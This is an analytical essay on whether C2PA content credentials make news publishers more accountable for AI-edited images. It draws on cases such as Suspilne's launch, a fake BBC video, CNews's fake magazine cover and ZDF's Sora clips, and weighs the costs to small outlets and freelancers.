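The launch statement does not describe an error that the system caught or prevented, and some of its claims go further than the technology. Suspilne's general producer says that the broadcaster's original content can now be quickly distinguished from synthetic content, and a developer says that algorithms under editorial supervision will let users know whether to trust an image without having to understand cryptography. A reader could take this to mean that the software checks whether the picture is true, but it checks the record, and Suspilne's editors judge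 whether the picture is true. If an editor approved a misleading picture, the mark would make it more persuasive.

Japanese broadcasters have reached a similar view of what the technology is for. In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, which reports on an October summit in Tokyo, 小寺 (2026) writes that people once expected C2PA to help expose fakes, but that the practical task is now to work out how to sign what is real. On that view, credentials are mainly a way for a publisher to claim its own work, and none of the three newsrooms should expect them to catch many AI edits.

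### The case that signing makes publishers more responsible

Publishers need to be able to identify their own work because impostors publish fakes under their names. In April 2022, a video with the BBC's logo and watermark blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that had killed 57 people at a station in the Donbas. The BBC had not made the video, but according to IBC, its head of technology forecasting, Laura Ellis, said that "the only thing we could do was tweet denials".

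If the BBC had already been signing all its videos, the missing signature would have been evidence that the video was fake, at least for copies that had not passed through a platform that deletes provenance records. Consistent signing gives a broadcaster a better defence than denial alone.

The same signature also ties the publisher to pictures it did issue. A newspaper that has signed a misleading photograph can't plausibly say that somebody forged it, unless it admits that it lost control of its key. Cryptographers call this non-repudiation, and it is probably the strongest argument that signing shifts responsibility. Any reader who saved the original signed file has evidence that the publisher issued it, even if the publisher later quietly replaces the picture on its website. Without a signature, critics would have only a screenshot that anybody could have faked.

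Signing also requires a newsroom to know more about its own work. France Télévisions had to connect its production systems so that the signing software received the journalists' names and footage sources. 小寺 lists five tasks for broadcasters:

- sign at capture
- use the organisation's own identity
- audit what the content management system keeps
- require C2PA support when buying equipment
- measure how many credentials survive the workflow

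The third and fifth would be useful even if no viewer opened a credential. A newsroom that measures where its records disappear will also learn where an undisclosed AI edit could enter unnoticed. Young and colleagues likewise list digital accountability, fraud prevention and risk management among the uses of these tools within organisations.

Publishers have a commercial reason to accept these obligations. IPTC cites a Media Futures study of 6,000 people in the US, UK and Norway, which found that provenance labels increased trust in news platforms. That should encourage signing, but it is a poor incentive for accuracy, because a publisher gains trust as soon as it displays the label and risks losing it only if somebody later finds a mistake.

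### Where consequences have come from

It is unclear whether any court, regulator or press council has relied on a Content Credential in a decision. In two recent cases, news organisations faced consequences for AI pictures by other means.

On the French channel CNews, the presenter Pascal Praud showed viewers a fake, AI-generated magazine cover featuring the politicians Yaël Braun-Pivet and Najat Vallaud-Belkacem. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Magazine Cover Broadcast on CNews Causes Misinformation* (2026), Braun-Pivet reported the broadcast to France's audiovisual regulator, Arcom, and the channel later acknowledged and corrected the error on air. She could identify the broadcaster without provenance metadata. The metadata could have helped before the broadcast if the image generator had attached it, it had survived, and someone at CNews had looked for it.

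The German public broadcaster ZDF recalled a correspondent in February 2026 over AI-generated clips. One of them had a visible watermark from OpenAI's video generator, Sora, according to eNCA (2026). The watermark already gave the information that provenance metadata is supposed to supply, and reading it required no validator. Better metadata would not have helped a newsroom that missed or ignored the watermark.

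ZDF said that, under its internal rules, its staff should not have used the material "without journalistic justification and without being categorised". The rules thus require staff to have a reason for using AI material and to label it. A credential can help with the labelling, and an employer can enforce both requirements.

A credential would be more useful when the facts are in dispute. Suppose the man removed from the demonstration picture complained to a press council, and the newspaper replied that he had never been in the shot. The camera's thumbnail would show that he had been. The council would still have to decide whether removing him was misleading, as it would for a picture altered by hand.

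### The case that it leaves responsibility where it was

Critics of provenance have reason to doubt that signing changes much, because platforms discard most records and the people who see a picture usually lack the evidence that the publisher signed it. This hurts honest publishers as well as their critics. RAND's *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security* (2025) raises the possibility of someone stripping a valid manifest from a genuine recording and then calling the recording a fabrication. A newspaper could respond by producing its signed original, but the response would reach fewer people than the accusation.

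The people most likely to publish deceptive edits have the least reason to sign them, so a system that holds signers responsible can end up scrutinising only the conscientious. If a newspaper declares that it used generative fill on a speck of dust, readers can criticise it for using AI, but someone who anonymously posts a fabricated riot has declared nothing and can't be identified. This is a strong objection to using provenance to police the internet, but a weaker one to using it to hold publishers responsible, because publishers are identifiable and have reputations whether or not they sign, and their audiences can ask why they don't.

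More troubling, a signature might shield the editor. The editing manifest for the demonstration picture records that Example Editor 5.0 removed a person. A newspaper under pressure could say that it used approved software, that the software recorded the edit correctly and that the credential was valid. All of this would be true, but it would not explain why the newspaper removed the man. Companies already do this when they answer complaints by pointing to a certified process instead of defending a decision.

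Disclosure can replace judgement in a similar way. If the removed man were a police officer standing among peaceful demonstrators, the label "Photograph, edited with AI" would be accurate, but the picture would still misrepresent the event. An editor who thinks disclosure is enough might publish it anyway. EU law slightly encourages this, because it exempts AI-written text from labelling when someone takes editorial responsibility for it, but requires a label on a deepfake photograph however carefully an editor has reviewed it. ZDF's statement implies a better rule for newsrooms, which is that a label never makes up for the lack of a reason.

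In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday warned that current watermarking could amount to symbolic compliance, in which companies adopt a measure that satisfies regulators on paper without giving anyone effective oversight. They proposed technical standards, independent auditing and enforcement as the remedy.

Their criticism now applies less to AI companies, because the EU's 2026 code requires signatories to open their detectors to researchers, and providers that break the law risk large fines. The criticism applies better to publishers. C2PA supplies a technical standard and IPTC checks identities, but neither audits whether a newsroom's credentials describe its edits honestly. IPTC does not list dishonest descriptions among its examples of grounds for withdrawal.

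Suspilne's launch of C2PA credentials shows how easily compliance can become symbolic, even when everyone means well. In its launch statement, the broadcaster said that using C2PA directly supports compliance with the AI Act, which requires machine-readable labels on AI-generated content. But that duty falls on the makers of AI systems, and signing a genuine photograph does nothing to fulfil it. Publishers that adopt credentials to comply may therefore sign only the pictures that raise no questions and assume they have complied.

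One test of whether a system is working or only symbolic is what happens when an outsider finds an undisclosed AI edit in a signed picture. In a working system, the newspaper has a named person to receive the complaint, an archive that can confirm the edit, a deadline for replying and a public log of corrections. A newspaper can set up all of these without changing the C2PA standard, but adopting the standard does not by itself provide any of them.

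### Who bears the burden

The parties that sign or handle provenance records do very different amounts of work for it, and they answer for different things:

| Party | Work required | What it has to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | One signing system for all its output | Whether its marks are present and detectable |
| Platform | Keeping records through every upload and resize | Under California law from 2027, whether it shows provenance data and keeps it |
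| Large publisher | Connecting signing to its production systems | The picture itself |
| Small outlet | Much the same, with few or no engineers | The picture itself |
| Freelancer | Buying compatible equipment and satisfying each client | The picture itself, to the client |

Publishers are the only organisations in the table that routinely answer for what a picture shows. They also depend on AI providers, which decide how much detail their tools record, and on platforms, which decide whether readers can see it.

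Even national broadcasters have needed time or help. France Télévisions spent six months on its trial. Suspilne had a grant for its two cameras and digital services, free certificates from SSL.com, and support from a volunteer engineering mentor. A local paper would have to find its own help or wait for cheaper tools. Product approval isn't quick either, and C2PA warns buyers that there is a queue. By mid-May 2026, products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest in joining.

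Publishers have to maintain their signing systems after launch. Over six months in 2026, Adobe disclosed more than 100 security vulnerabilities in the open-source software that many C2PA products rely on. A large publisher has staff to install the fixes, but a small one might leave a faulty system signing media in its name for months.

Shared tools would make C2PA easier to adopt. According to SIDN's *Technology as trustmark*, many Dutch media organisations lack the time, knowledge or resources to adopt it, so Media Campus NL and the company Dawn Technology are developing a reusable open-source system and a public checking service. The system would link signatures to verifiable electronic identities. But under IPTC's rules, a small outlet can't join the publishers' list with a vendor's shared certificate. The rule protects readers from impostors and also means each outlet needs its own certificate.

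Freelancers are in a weaker position. IPTC's list is for organisations, and its application form asks for the name of a registered legal entity, so a photographer working alone has to rely on a client to vouch for the published picture. She may also get more of the blame. If a manifest shows that she used generative fill at 14:32 but does not record the editor's approval at 15:10, the evidence will point to her alone, even if the editor asked for the change. A fair system would record both the edit and the approval, and let her keep a signed copy of each.

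Platforms have more engineers than any of these publishers and control whether provenance records reach the public. If lawmakers want provenance to support accountability, requiring platforms to preserve these records would probably achieve more per pound spent than pressing small newsrooms to sign. It would also make signing worthwhile for newsrooms that choose to do it.

In the meantime, a small outlet can get most of the benefit with ordinary files. It can store each original photograph beside the published version, note who made and approved any AI edit, and show both pictures to anyone with a serious complaint. An outsider would have to trust that the stored original was genuine, but a trusted time-stamp obtained on the day of publication would at least prove that the file existed before the complaint.
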